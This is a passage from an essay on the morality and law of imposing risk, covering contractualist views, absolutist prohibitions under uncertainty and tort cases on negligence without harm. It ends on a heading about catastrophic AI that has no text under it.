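Fried suspects that contractualists will abandon such verdicts when society would lose too much by them. If each of the five million gained $99, the factory would produce $495 million in benefits against $100,000 in risks, and the neighbours could still veto it. But those who gain could keep the factory open by paying each neighbour $100, which would cost them two cents apiece. The neighbours would then have no ex ante complaint, and anyone who preferred to keep the two cents would have a very weak one. A consequentialist may welcome the factory whether or not anyone pays, so consequentialists and contractualists differ about what people owe one another.

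### What happens to the person who is hurt?

The same payment leads to Endörfer's main objection to the ex ante view. For Jeb, the farmer under the flight path, a flat payment of $1 and a promise of $1 million if he loses his arm are worth the same beforehand. If the airlines raise the flat payment to $2, it is the better option on the ex ante view for anyone who is neutral about risk. When the debris hits Jeb, the airlines can tell him that he has already been paid $2, which Endörfer calls callous.

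Kumar would give Jeb a claim to compensation and require airlines to take due care. Endörfer agrees that compensation improves Jeb's prospects, but a flat payment does too, and the ex ante view has no other standard for choosing between them. A general duty to help people in need would not solve the problem either. If it required the airlines to cover Jeb's whole loss, the ex post view could also permit flying, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage. A duty to provide only first aid would leave him much worse off than he needs to be.

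A more promising reply is that most people are averse to risk and would rather be insured than receive $2. Endörfer answers that a large enough flat payment, such as $10,000, would change their minds, and that contractualists can't object to the huge total cost if each payer's share is small. But the share might be large. Paying $10,000 to each of the ten million people under the flight paths would cost $100 billion, or $1,000 for each of 100 million passengers. Insurance, which compensates only the ten or so people who are injured, would cost each passenger about ten cents. Passengers therefore have a good personal reason to prefer insurance, and in this case the ex ante view can require it.

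Endörfer prefers the ex post view, and argues that compensation makes it much less restrictive than its critics think. If the airlines fully compensate Jeb for his injury, he no longer has the strongest complaint, and people who want to fly can reasonably reject a ban. Compensation does not help with deaths. Where a practice prevents more deaths than it causes, as with speeding ambulances, Endörfer lets the greater number decide between equally serious complaints. But most flights save no lives. Endörfer accepts that, without some special justification, the ex post view forbids flights if falling debris will almost certainly kill somebody, and suggests that perhaps we should not route planes over people's homes or set speed limits that are almost certain to cause deaths. For a whole country, that could rule out almost any speed limit at which cars would still be useful.

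## How should a strict prohibition treat an act that only might break it?

Contractualists settle what A may do by asking what B and everyone else could reasonably object to. Many people instead start from prohibitions they already accept, such as "never kill an innocent person". Absolutists hold that nobody may break certain prohibitions, however much good would come of it. Kant held this about breaking promises, and the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held it about knowingly punishing people for crimes they did not commit. But absolutists often have to act without knowing whether the act would break a prohibition. A juror cannot be certain that a defendant is guilty, and anyone may have made a promise and forgotten it.

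### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that absolutists have no acceptable way to treat an act that only might break a prohibition. (This is Michael Smith, not the Smith who devised low-risk roulette.) In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting him dead. You believe that you ought to kill someone who is deliberately trying to kill others, but that you may never kill an innocent person, even one who endangers others by accident. You can't tell whether this skier knows what he is doing.

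If any chance that he is innocent rules out shooting him, you have to let the ten people die, however small the chance. The same rule would forbid almost everything else, so the paralysis problem arises even for people who don't believe in a right against risk. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that an absolute duty to keep promises would be even more restrictive, because whatever you do might break a promise you have forgotten. But if only certainty that he is innocent rules out shooting him, the prohibition will almost never apply, since people are almost never certain.

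Some absolutists forbid only intentional harm. Drivers do not intend to hit anyone, so they could still drive while refusing to take any chance of breaking this prohibition. Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain even of their own intentions. A bigger problem is that you do intend to kill the skier but don't know whether he is innocent. An absolutist could try forbidding only killings in which the victim's innocence is part of the plan. But then, as Huemer notes, a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrendering could say that the plan would have worked just as well if everyone there had been a soldier.

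The remaining option is a limit somewhere between zero and certainty. Suppose you may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5 per cent. Now two skiers are coming down different paths, each about to kill a different group of ten, and each has an independent 4 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

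1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.0784

or 7.84 per cent, so it seems that you may not shoot both.

An absolutist could reply that the limit applies only to single acts, so you may kill both skiers if you fire twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* answers this with a marksman who has only one bullet but can kill both skiers with it. Firing is then a single act with a 7.84 per cent chance of killing an innocent person, so the limit forbids it, but it is hard to believe that the number of bullets affects whether you may kill the skiers.

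The limit violates Huemer's principle that if you may do one thing whether or not you do another, and may do the other whether or not you do the first, then you may do both. The words "whether or not" are needed because some acts interfere with each other. For example, a bomb-disposal officer might defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. The skiers are different because shooting one doesn't affect whether the other is innocent or how many people he will kill.

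Any view that gives one kind of value absolute priority over another has the same problem. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. Suppose you think, similarly, that a chance above 5 per cent of producing a masterpiece matters more than any amount of help for people whose lives are only just worth living. You have $20,000 to give away, and two artists each need $10,000 to keep working. Each has a 4 per cent chance of producing a masterpiece. Either gift is a mistake when considered alone, because the money would do more good for the poor. But the two gifts together have a 7.84 per cent chance of producing at least one masterpiece, so you ought to make them both.

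### Counting earlier risks against later ones

Some absolutists, including Anscombe, would let you kill the skier even if he were innocent, so Huemer prefers to discuss the punishment of innocent people, a much less controversial case. One way to defend the limit is to apply it to everything an agent does, taken together, so that each risk uses up part of an allowance. After shooting one skier at a 4 per cent risk, you may shoot the second only if the chance that he is innocent is at most about 1 per cent.

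This seems reasonable for two acts but not for a criminal justice system. Huemer imagines a court that convicts people only if their chance of being innocent is below a thousandth of the limit, which is one in 20,000 if the limit is 5 per cent. If each conviction carried that risk, the 1,026th would bring the chance of having punished at least one innocent person above 5 per cent, and a large country would have to stop punishing people altogether.

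We could avoid this by counting each juror's risks separately, but then the standard of proof would depend on who was on the jury. First-time jurors could convict a defendant who was 95 per cent likely to be guilty, while jurors who had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence would need to be about 99 per cent sure. Similarly, a soldier could fire early in a war on evidence that would be too weak a month later, although a mistake would be just as bad for the person he shot.

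### One person at a time

Philosophers soon defended deontology, the family of theories built on duties and prohibitions, against this argument, including Patrick Hawley in *Moral Absolutism Defended* (2008). *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch 2008) proposed applying the limit to each possible victim separately. It argues that the prohibition on killing is based on the status of individual people, so each skier has a claim against you, but the pair has no additional claim. On this view, since each skier has only a 4 per cent chance of being wrongly killed, you may shoot them both, with one bullet or two. Courts may also go on convicting people, even if they are almost certain to punish somebody innocent, because no particular innocent person is likely to be punished.

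On this view, the order and number of an agent's acts don't matter as long as the acts endanger different people. But if two acts each have an independent 4 per cent chance of violating the same person's rights, the limit allows either one alone but forbids doing both. Huemer accepts that this is less troubling, because such cases are rarer.

Huemer's main objection uses a case in which a soldier in a just war can use any of three tactics. Each would end the war and save many more lives than it took. The soldier may not impose a risk of more than 10 per cent on any innocent person.

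| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building of 500 people, who are either all civilians or all soldiers | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The limit forbids only the first tactic, so if the soldier has to choose between shooting the brother and destroying a city, he must destroy the city. A threshold for claims led to a similar result when the poison went into the river instead of the pond, but here a soldier takes the poisoner's place, and he is certain to kill a million people.

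In another example, from Tenenbaum's *Action, Deontology, and Risk* (2017), city officials warn you that driving to a shop for running shoes will release a virus from your car and almost certainly kill one person somewhere in the world. Each person's risk is only about one in seven billion, but you plainly may not go. Tenenbaum adds that whoever dies will have a complaint against you, and that you knew beforehand that someone would have one.

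Aboodi and colleagues could forbid the trip on other grounds. Even when a risk is below the limit, you still have to weigh the good and bad results, and a pair of shoes is not worth a life. This reply does not work for the soldier, who never gets to compare the results because the prohibition already rules out shooting the brother.

### Discounting a prohibition by its probability

Huemer recommends giving up absolute priority. If the certainty of breaking a prohibition counts against an act with some finite weight W, then a probability p of breaking it counts with weight

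p × W

This resembles McCarthy's way of weighing claims, but it applies to any prohibition, including one against breaking promises. Suppose you may kill an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others. Killing then counts as 1,000 times worse than letting someone die, so a 4 per cent chance of killing an innocent skier counts as much as 40 deaths you fail to prevent. You may not shoot him to save ten people. You also may not shoot two such skiers to save 20 people, because the two shots together count as much as 80 deaths. If each skier's chance of being innocent were half a per cent, you could shoot either or both. It makes no difference whether you count the shots separately or together, or how many bullets you have.

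A long series of small risks causes no contradiction either. If a court may convict one person on certain evidence, it may convict a million people on equally good evidence, provided each conviction does as much good as the first. The court will punish some innocent people, but it has already taken that risk into account in each case.

An absolutist cannot accept this, because a large enough good could then justify even an act that is certain to kill an innocent person. One way to keep the prohibition absolute is to compare options first by their chance of breaking it, and to consider other reasons only when those chances are equal. But then you would have to let any number of people die to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of killing an innocent person. The philosophers Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach have suggested putting a ceiling on the value of good results instead. For example, each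 further life saved could add a little less value than the one before, so that no number of lives is worth more than 100, while killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. You may then never knowingly kill an innocent person, but you may take up to a 10 per cent risk of doing so if you can save enough lives.

The ceiling brings back a form of the original problem. Suppose that saving ten lives is worth 10 and saving twenty is worth 18, and that each skier has a 0.95 per cent chance of being innocent. If you shoot one skier, the risk of killing an innocent person counts 9.5 against it and the lives saved count 10 in favour. If you shoot both, the figures are 19 against and 18 in favour. So you may shoot either skier but not both. The theory can explain this, since saving ten people is worth less once you have already saved ten others. However, the second group could reasonably object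 that their lives matter as much as anyone's.

The problem gets worse over a long series of risky acts. Suppose punishing an innocent person also has a disvalue of 1,000. A conviction with a one-in-20,000 chance of error then has a disvalue of 0.05, and 2,000 such convictions have a disvalue of 100, which is as much as any number of saved lives could be worth. Capping the total disvalue of wrongful punishment would avoid this, but then each additional innocent person punished would count for less than the last.

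Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* proves a more general result. Suppose an absolutist rule always gives an answer, permitting some risks of breaking a prohibition and forbidding others. If the rule judges each act only by its own possible results and their probabilities, it will sometimes give different verdicts on morally equivalent acts, such as two shots and one shot that does the same thing. A rule that also compares an act with its alternatives can avoid this. But comparison alone would not help much with the skiers, because not shooting is always less likely to kill an innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lee-Stronach has elsewhere combined absolute priority with ignoring very small probabilities. We would then need to know how small a probability must be to be ignored, and whether to assess the two shots separately or together.

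The same tension arises for people who are not absolutists about killing. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* starts from the common belief that saving a life is more important than preventing any number of headaches. Most people would also prevent a huge number of headaches rather than remove a tiny risk of death. But an agency that made this choice ten million times, at a risk of one in a million each time, could expect about ten people to die so that others could avoid headaches. Lazar suggests that running such risks repeatedly still seems permissible.

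### Endangering someone as a different kind of act

Tenenbaum thinks deontologists should not multiply by probabilities. Multiplying makes sense for people who want to maximise some value, as investors do. But even if lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, as a deontologist may think, it does not follow that an act with a 10 per cent chance of being a lie is a tenth as disrespectful. Suppose you have forgotten what you promised your wife. You think you are slightly more likely to have promised to buy yogurt than anything else, though not very likely. If your duty were to maximise the expected amount of promise-keeping, you would have to buy yogurt. Tenenbaum thinks your duty is to find out what you promised. If you can't, he thinks you no longer have a duty to keep that promise, though you may owe your wife something for having forgotten.

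In Tenenbaum's view, moral rules apply to what people do intentionally, and what they can do intentionally depends on what they know. If a guest might be vegetarian, a host who wants to cook meat should ask rather than estimate the probability. Most of the time people can find out what they need to know. When they can't, uncertainty changes which acts are open to them. Killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk are different kinds of act, governed by different rules. For example, the rules might allow us to endanger others only for a very important purpose, but to impose trivial risks for small benefits.

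The boundaries between these kinds of act are vague and need not match any particular probability. Tenenbaum claims to be a mediocre driver and a very bad shot, so he might be more likely to kill someone by driving him home than by firing a few bullets at him from ten metres away. Yet only the shooting counts as endangering him. This fits our judgements about low-risk roulette and making toast very well. But a theory of risk has to explain those judgements, and we don't explain them by saying that the gun endangers the sleeper and the toaster does not. Tenenbaum mainly aims to show that deontologists can draw such distinctions without multiplying.

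The size of a possible harm is also hard to keep out of the calculation. In another of Tenenbaum's cases, a man charges children $20 to pet his llama. He knows that it doesn't spit, so he may let a girl who hates being spat on pet it. He then learns that llama saliva would leave her in agony for life. He should now turn her away, even though he has no new evidence about whether the llama spits. Someone who multiplies the chance of a harm by its size can easily explain this, since the same small chance now carries a far greater harm. Tenenbaum's explanation is that the man no longer knows that the llama won't spit, because knowledge may require better evidence when more is at stake. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, but even if it does, the man's duty depends on how bad the harm would be and how strong his evidence is, much as it would if he multiplied.

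### When every act is permissible but the series is not

On Tenenbaum's view, which doesn't rely on percentages, you may shoot both skiers if you know that each is trying to kill people, and neither if you don't. Most people probably wouldn't claim to know that a skier is guilty if there were a 4 per cent chance that he was innocent, so you might have to let all twenty people die.

But someone can know each of many things without knowing that all of them are true. A soldier may know, each time he fires, that his target is a wrongful attacker, but in a long enough war he will no longer know that he has never killed an innocent person. So the prohibition seems to forbid him to fight if he considers the whole war before joining, even though it never forbids him to fire if he considers one shot at a time.

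Tenenbaum argues that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act in it is permissible. Suppose you take your dog to an office where one unknown colleague has a severe allergy. The colleague will fall ill only if a lift breaks down with the colleague and the dog inside. If the chance of this is one in a million per ride and you take 500 rides a year, the yearly risk is about one in 2,000. You then become the lift operator and take 50,000 rides a year, which raises the yearly risk to nearly 5 per cent. If the colleague had fallen ill before your promotion, you could have called it a tragic coincidence, but you can't say that as the lift operator, because it was likely to happen sooner or later. Tenenbaum concludes that the operator may bring the dog occasionally but not every day.

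This conclusion seems right, but multiplication can explain it too. The operator gets the same benefit as before, a dog's company at work, at a hundred times the risk to the colleague. Tenenbaum's example of cycling in city traffic avoids this problem, because each trip is as convenient as the last. Suppose each trip carries a one-in-50,000 chance of a serious accident. You might cycle to one concert but decide not to cycle to work for ten years, since 5,000 trips would give you about a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one accident. On the standard theory of rational choice, this is inconsistent if each trip has the same value, because the total convenience increases along with the risk. Tenenbaum thinks it is rational to accept small risks now and then while avoiding a large risk over a lifetime. A critic could reply that people who reason this way overlook that the convenience of 5,000 trips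 is also worth a lot.

Vishnu Sridharan defends a view like Tenenbaum's in *The Moral Evaluation of Repeated Risks* (2025). Sridharan argues that it may be permissible to take each risk in a series even though the agent ought not to carry out the series, because evaluating an action is different from evaluating a sequence of actions. If this is right, Jackson and Smith's result for two shots is not a contradiction. But killing both skiers with a single bullet is one action, so we would still need to explain why it is wrong when killing either of them would be permissible.

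The distinction also gives people little help in deciding when to stop. The lift operator may bring the dog today, and tomorrow, but not every day. Some familiar duties are like this. People who ought to visit an elderly parent may not have to go on any particular day, but they fail in their duty if they always put it off. The operator can adopt a policy, such as bringing the dog once a month, but the view doesn't determine whether the policy should be once a month or once a week.

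Cutting back is not always possible, since an army can't fight a war effectively by firing only rarely. Tenenbaum accepts that if the whole series is wrong in such a case, each act in it may be wrong too. But he thinks that declaring war or setting up courts is a different kind of act from firing a gun or convicting a defendant, with different aims, so different prohibitions may apply. This could make it permissible to set up courts, but only if the prohibition on punishing innocent people does not apply to setting them up. Anscombe's prohibition was on knowingly punishing the innocent, and anyone who sets up courts for a whole country knows that the courts will punish some innocent people.

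## What does tort law do about wrongful risk that harms no one?

Courts have to decide the cases people bring to them, so they can't leave open, as philosophers can, how a prohibition applies to an act that only might break it. In accident law, judges have settled on the rule that someone who carelessly endangers another person owes that person nothing unless harm results. If people have a right against risk, this rule seems to give them no way to enforce it, and a sceptic could conclude that the law has never recognised such a right. Whether that follows depends on why courts require harm and on what else the law does about danger.

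### What a claimant has to prove

Most accident cases fall under the tort of negligence. According to Yehuda Adar and Ronen Perry's *Negligence Without Harm* (2022), an American claimant usually has to prove four elements. Suppose A speeds through town and runs B over. B must show that A owed B a duty of care, that A breached it by driving carelessly, that B suffered harm, and that A's carelessness caused the harm.

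A must have owed the duty to B in particular. The most famous case on this point is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), which Ramakrishnan (2026) discusses in *What Is a Tort?* A railway employee carelessly jostled a man who was jumping onto a departing train, and the man dropped a package that turned out to contain explosives. The explosion knocked heavy scales at the other end of the station onto Helen Palsgraf. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that she could not recover, because nobody could have foreseen any danger to her. Even if the employee was careless towards the man with the package, he had not wronged her.

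Courts are just as strict about harm. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Oregon rejected a claim by a smoker who said that cigarettes had increased her risk of lung cancer. The court held that a threat of future harm was not enough. One federal appeals court wrote that speeding is "wrongful, but not tortious, if no one is injured." French and German law also require harm.

These rules give the victim of Russian roulette very little recourse. The player did not touch his sleeping housemate, so he committed no battery. He committed no assault either, because assault requires the victim to expect to be struck, and she was asleep. She cannot sue for negligence because she was not harmed. Yet if a stranger walks across her lawn, she can sue for trespass without proving any damage.

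### Fate and Fortune

The harm requirement also makes liability depend heavily on luck. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, quotes a story by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron about two drivers named Fate and Fortune. Both are driving down a city street at about the speed limit, and each glances for a moment at a sale advertised in a shop window. Fortune finishes his journey safely. Fate fails to notice that the traffic has slowed and hits a motorcyclist named Hurt, who will spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Hurt sues for $5 million, enough to bankrupt Fate, while Fortune, who was equally careless, owes nothing.

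Lapses like theirs are very common. A study published by the US Department of Transportation in 1970 found that drivers in Washington, D.C. who had gone five years without an accident still averaged at least nine errors in five minutes of driving.

Zipursky, in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*, points out that criminal law and everyday blame raise similar puzzles. Courts have traditionally punished a murderer more severely than someone who fires the same shot and happens to miss. But they do punish the person who misses, whereas Fortune pays no damages. Luck also affects victims, since Hurt would have had the same injuries but no negligence claim if a careful driver had hit him. *Accident Law for Egalitarians* objects both to unequal liability for similar wrongs and to unequal compensation for similar injuries.

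The legal scholar Christopher Schroeder, whom *Tort Law and Moral Luck* (2007) lists with Waldron among those who consider tort law morally arbitrary, proposed a different basis for liability. In *Rights Against Risks* (1986), Schroeder had asked how a theory of individual rights, rather than a comparison of costs and benefits, should deal with risky activities. In 1990 he argued that people should be liable for increasing risks, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The thought is that drivers control how much danger they create, but not whether a motorcyclist happens to be in the way. Suppose that a glance at a shop window has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $5 million injury. Fate and Fortune would then each owe

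1/100,000 × $5,000,000 = $50

As in the earlier scheme with ten drivers, the payments should cover the injuries over time.

This would be fairer to Fate, but it requires someone to notice the glances. Nobody saw Fortune look at the shoes, and if ordinary drivers make nine errors every five minutes, no authority could charge them for each one. Schroeder accepted that his system would cost substantially more to run than the present one. Liability insurance does something similar more cheaply, since Fate and Fortune both pay premiums and the insurer pays Hurt.

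Keating would reduce the role of luck by holding the organisations behind risky activities liable for the accidents those activities cause, even when nobody was at fault. One moment of bad luck can ruin a single driver, but a company with thousands of vans can expect a fairly steady number of accidents each year and include the cost in its prices. Under both arrangements, though, people receive money only if they are hurt, so the people Fortune endangered have no claim against him.

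### Why should only Fate pay?

Many legal philosophers think that the law treats Fate and Fortune correctly, usually on grounds of corrective justice, the view that a wrongdoer must repair the loss he wrongfully caused his victim. Ernest Weinrib, one of its best-known defenders, argues that an injury is what connects a particular wrongdoer to a particular victim. Fortune's lapse slightly endangered everyone on the street, but if no one was hurt, no one stands out as the person he wronged. Arthur Ripstein holds that tort law protects what people already have, such as their bodies and property, and that damages give back what the wrongdoer took, as far as money can. On this view, Fortune owes no damages because he took nothing.

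This explains why Fortune owes no compensation, but it doesn't show that the people he endangered should have no legal complaint at all. Adar and Perry reply to Weinrib that the duty of care already connects the parties, since a court has to decide whether A owed B a duty before it can hold A liable for B's injuries. They add that people can sue over breach of contract, libel or trespass without proving loss. They also find support in theories that were meant to explain only why people owe compensation for injuries. Fletcher, for example, locates the wrong in a nonreciprocal risk, which exists before anyone is hurt.

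On this basis, Adar and Perry call the law of negligence incoherent. They argue that if a careless act breaches a duty, it is already a legal wrong, and courts should offer some remedy for it. If it becomes a wrong only when someone is hurt, courts should stop calling the carelessness a breach.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, argue that there are no inchoate torts, meaning that tort law has no equivalent of the crime of attempted murder. In their view, negligence law gives people duties to take care not to injure others, rather than duties to avoid creating risks. Adar and Perry object that courts have never imposed an absolute duty not to injure, because a careful driver who hits someone is not liable. But the duty could be not to injure people through carelessness, which is roughly how Ripstein understands it. Only a driver who is careless and injures someone breaches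 that duty. The law is then consistent, because the carelessness that lawyers call the "breach" is only one part of breaching the duty.

This duty gives Fortune as little guidance as it would have given the engineer at the weak bridge. While Fortune is looking at the shoes, he can't know whether he is breaching it. A defender could rightly reply that the only safe way to comply is to drive carefully, but that suggests careful driving is part of what Fortune owes the people around him.

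Stephen Perry starts from the claim that people can be responsible for an outcome, even if luck played a large part in it, as long as they could have foreseen and avoided it. Fate could have foreseen that looking away might injure someone, and could easily have kept his eyes on the road. Once Hurt is injured, somebody has to bear the loss, and Fate, unlike Hurt, was careless.

This is convincing as an argument about Fate and Hurt, but it leaves Waldron's complaint largely unanswered, because the loss does not have to fall on either of them. All the careless drivers in the city could share it, or all the drivers, or the taxpayers. Fried similarly criticizes the whole corrective-justice literature for studying tort law in isolation, which gives the impression that only the injurer could pay.

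### Poisoned wells

Another way to give people a claim for being endangered is to count the danger as the harm. If Claire Finkelstein is right that exposure to risk is itself a harm, claimants can satisfy the harm requirement without any change in the law. Damages would equal the increase in the probability of an injury multiplied by the size of that injury. This theory has the weaknesses discussed earlier, such as counting some harms twice. Courts have not adopted it, though often for different reasons than the philosophers give, as some of the leading cases show.

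One of these is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Ayers v. Township of Jackson*, decided in 1987. The township had opened a landfill in 1972, failed to monitor the liquid waste dumped there, and ignored limits on trench depth. Chemicals seeped into the wells of nearby residents. Tests identified twelve, four of them known to cause cancer, and some residents had been drinking the water for up to six years. In November 1978 the local board of health told them to stop. For nearly two years they had no running water and relied on deliveries, mostly in barrels that weighed over 100 pounds when full.

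None of the 339 claimants sued over an existing illness. They sought compensation for the disruption to their lives, their distress, the cost of annual medical examinations and their increased risk of disease. The court upheld about $5.4 million for the disruption. It refused about $2.1 million for distress, because a state statute barred such awards against public bodies. It also refused damages for the increased risk. The claimants' toxicologist had testified that their risk of cancer was higher, but that nobody could calculate by how much because too little was known about how the chemicals interact.

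The judges held that an increased risk of disease from significant exposure was clearly an "injury" under the statute, meaning an invasion of a legally protected interest. They objected to awarding damages for it on practical grounds. Courts would face vast numbers of claims about illnesses that might never occur, and juries would have no guidance on how much to award. They also cited a Massachusetts case in which the judge had worried that such awards would pay too little to people who fell ill and give a windfall to everyone else. Paying Jeb and his neighbours a dollar each before the debris falls has the same problem.

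The court did award about $8.2 million for medical examinations, or roughly $24,000 per resident. It borrowed an example from another court, in which a motorcyclist runs a red light and knocks down a pedestrian, Jones, who lands on his head. Doctors recommend tests, which find nothing wrong. Jones should still be able to recover the cost of the tests, because he needed them only because of the rider's carelessness. By the same reasoning, a doctor could sensibly examine a child who had drunk the well water for years, even if the child's risk was only slightly above average.

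The residents could still sue later if they fell ill. But the court admitted that they might never prove that the water had caused their illness, since cancer can take decades to appear and has many other causes. Some victims who are refused damages for the risk may therefore never be compensated for the harm either.

### Asbestos and a lost chance

The US Supreme Court was less generous to Michael Buckley, a pipe fitter whose employer, the Metro-North railway, had negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years. His experts put his added risk of death from asbestos-related disease at between 1 and 5 per cent. Buckley had no symptoms, but sued for his fear of cancer and the cost of medical check-ups. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the court held that contact with asbestos dust was not the kind of physical impact that would entitle him to damages for distress before he had symptoms.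 It also refused a lump sum for the check-ups, noting that tens of millions of people might have been exposed to substances that would justify similar monitoring. Adar and Perry read the judgment as partly reflecting a concern that payments to healthy people would use up money needed for those who become ill.

In *Johnston v NEI International Combustion* (2007), the House of Lords, then the highest British court, heard claims from workers who did have a physical sign of exposure. Their employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos, and they had developed pleural plaques, which are areas of thickened tissue on the membrane around the lungs. Plaques almost never cause symptoms and do not turn into other diseases, but they show that a person has inhaled asbestos, which can cause fatal diseases. The workers argued that the plaques, the risk and their anxiety together amounted to damage,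 even if none of them did alone. The judges unanimously disagreed. They held that a symptomless change left the workers no worse off, and that things that were not damage separately could not be added together to make damage. The Scottish Parliament responded with a 2009 law that lets people in Scotland claim for plaques.

The ruling is odder than it first looks, because English courts do award damages for risk as long as the claim doesn't rest on the risk alone. A worker whose asbestos exposure has already made him slightly breathless can recover for both the breathlessness and his chance of later developing cancer. A worker with plaques may have the same chance of cancer but gets nothing for it.

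Medical cases raise the question of what to do when carelessness removes a chance of recovery. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had told a patient that a lump under his arm was harmless. The lump was a cancer of the lymphatic system, and the mistake delayed his treatment by about nine months. The trial judge found that the delay had cut his chance of surviving for ten years without the disease from 42 to 25 per cent. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two. He would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment, so he could not prove that the delay had deprived him of a cure, and the majority refused to treat the lost chance as a harm in itself.

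Many American courts would have let him recover. They multiply the full damages by the reduction in the patient's chances, so if a lost cure were worth £100,000, he would have received

(0.42 − 0.25) × £100,000 = £17,000

The English rule treats similar patients very differently. A patient whose chance fell from 55 to 38 per cent and who was not cured could recover the full £100,000, because prompt treatment would probably have worked. Lord Nicholls, who dissented, thought that both patients had lost something valuable. Baroness Hale, in the majority, saw that compensating lost chances would also reduce awards, since doctors who now pay in full would ask to pay only for the percentage they took away. The claim was also difficult because the actual patient was still alive ten years after the misdiagnosis, so losing the chance might not have harmed him.

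### Before anyone is hurt

Damages come after the harm, but a court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Judges have long used injunctions against trespass, and they later began using them to protect reputations and business interests. Adar and Perry find it strange that courts do not use them to stop negligence, which threatens people's lives and health. Buckley could not have obtained an injunction under negligence law while he was still breathing asbestos, because without harm he had no claim.

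An older doctrine, known by the Latin phrase *quia timet* ("because he fears"), allows a court to act before a wrong is complete, but only if harm is highly probable. Suppose the sleeping housemate discovers that the player intends to repeat the game every night for a month. Her chance of surviving 30 nights is

(5/6)^30 ≈ 0.004

so she could presumably get an order to stop him. If he chose each night from a pile of 100,000 revolvers with one bullet among them, the chance that he would kill her in a month would be about one in 20,000, and the doctrine would probably not help her. Adar and Perry know of no negligence case in which a court has applied it.

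Criminal law deals with both games more directly. New York, for example, makes it an offence to recklessly create a substantial risk of serious physical injury to another person, even if no one is hurt or frightened. Whether one bullet among 100,000 revolvers creates a "substantial" risk is debatable, but the ordinary game clearly does. Drunk driving is similarly a crime even when the driver gets home safely.

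Collins (2011) observes in *Strange Bedfellows?* that environmental regulation is based mainly on risk, while environmental tort law is based on injury. Courts can also act on risk. In *Ayers*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey cited a 1975 decision about an iron-ore plant that was discharging waste into Lake Superior and the air of a nearby town. The federal judges could not say that the waste was more likely than not to harm anybody, but they still required the company to reduce the danger on reasonable terms, as a precaution.

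This doesn't clearly support rights against risk, because the state may be acting for the public, as it does when it punishes tax evasion, rather than enforcing any one person's right. A prosecutor may still charge the player even if the sleeping housemate forgives him.

### No right, or the wrong remedy?

The main reasons for refusing damages for risk in *Ayers* and *Buckley* would apply even if people had a right against being endangered. They therefore leave open whether that right exists, although the sceptic argued that courts would award damages if it did. Adar and Perry note that for every person who suffers from a 1 per cent risk, about a hundred have been exposed to it. If all of them could claim damages, the cost of hearing their cases might exceed the harm itself, and the defendant might have no money left for those who later fell ill.

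The judges in the pleural plaques case relied less on practical worries than on their holding that the workers had suffered no damage. Thomson could agree, because she thought a person who escapes a danger unhurt has not been harmed. But the sleeping housemate can have a claim against the game even if it leaves the housemate no worse off, just as a landowner has a claim against a trespasser who does no harm.

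Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, gives another reason not to infer the duty from the damages. Under strict liability the two match, because a company can do everything required of it by paying for whatever harm it causes. But negligence law requires care beforehand, partly because no payment can make up for an injury such as death. A factory owner who skips a cheap safety check breaches the duty of care, even with money set aside to pay the families of any workers who die. So people have a legal interest in others taking care, and damages do not measure that interest.

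McCarthy can even explain why Fortune pays nothing. Negligence law gives people something like the guarantee in his Natural Lottery Rule, at least against careless drivers, and especially where drivers must carry insurance. On this view, the people on the street had a right against the risk, and Fortune's liability for any injury was their compensation. The explanation fails where such liability is worth little, as it was for Hurt if Fate had no insurance, and for the New Jersey residents if they could never prove what made them ill.

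On Ramakrishnan's view, torts are rules about when one person is morally liable to pay another, and the payer need not have wronged the person paid. He distinguishes breaching a duty of conduct, which depends on the evidence available at the time, from infringing a right against injury, which depends on what actually happened. Lawyers often conflate the two. In many cases, he thinks, a person is liable because he infringed such a right and was responsible for doing so. If that is right, Fortune may have wronged everyone he endangered without owing them anything, and tort law gives us no evidence about whether he wronged them. Fried reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that what conduct to prohibit and who should pay for its results are separate questions, which negligence law happens to settle together.

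If the harm requirement doesn't refute the right, we can ask what remedy would suit it. Adar and Perry suggest damages based on the risk, injunctions, small symbolic awards, extra damages to punish reckless conduct, and orders to hand over any profit from the carelessness. An injunction has a clear advantage in cases of mass exposure, because one successful claimant can protect everybody. Goldberg and Zipursky think courts should similarly treat requests for medical monitoring as requests for an order to fund care before an injury has occurred, rather than for damages.

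Such orders work only while there is still something to prevent. A court could have ordered Metro-North to give Buckley a mask, and could still order it to pay for his check-ups. It could do nothing useful about Fortune, because his lapse was over in seconds and nobody knew that he had put them in danger.

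## Does building potentially catastrophic AI infringe the rights of those it endangers?

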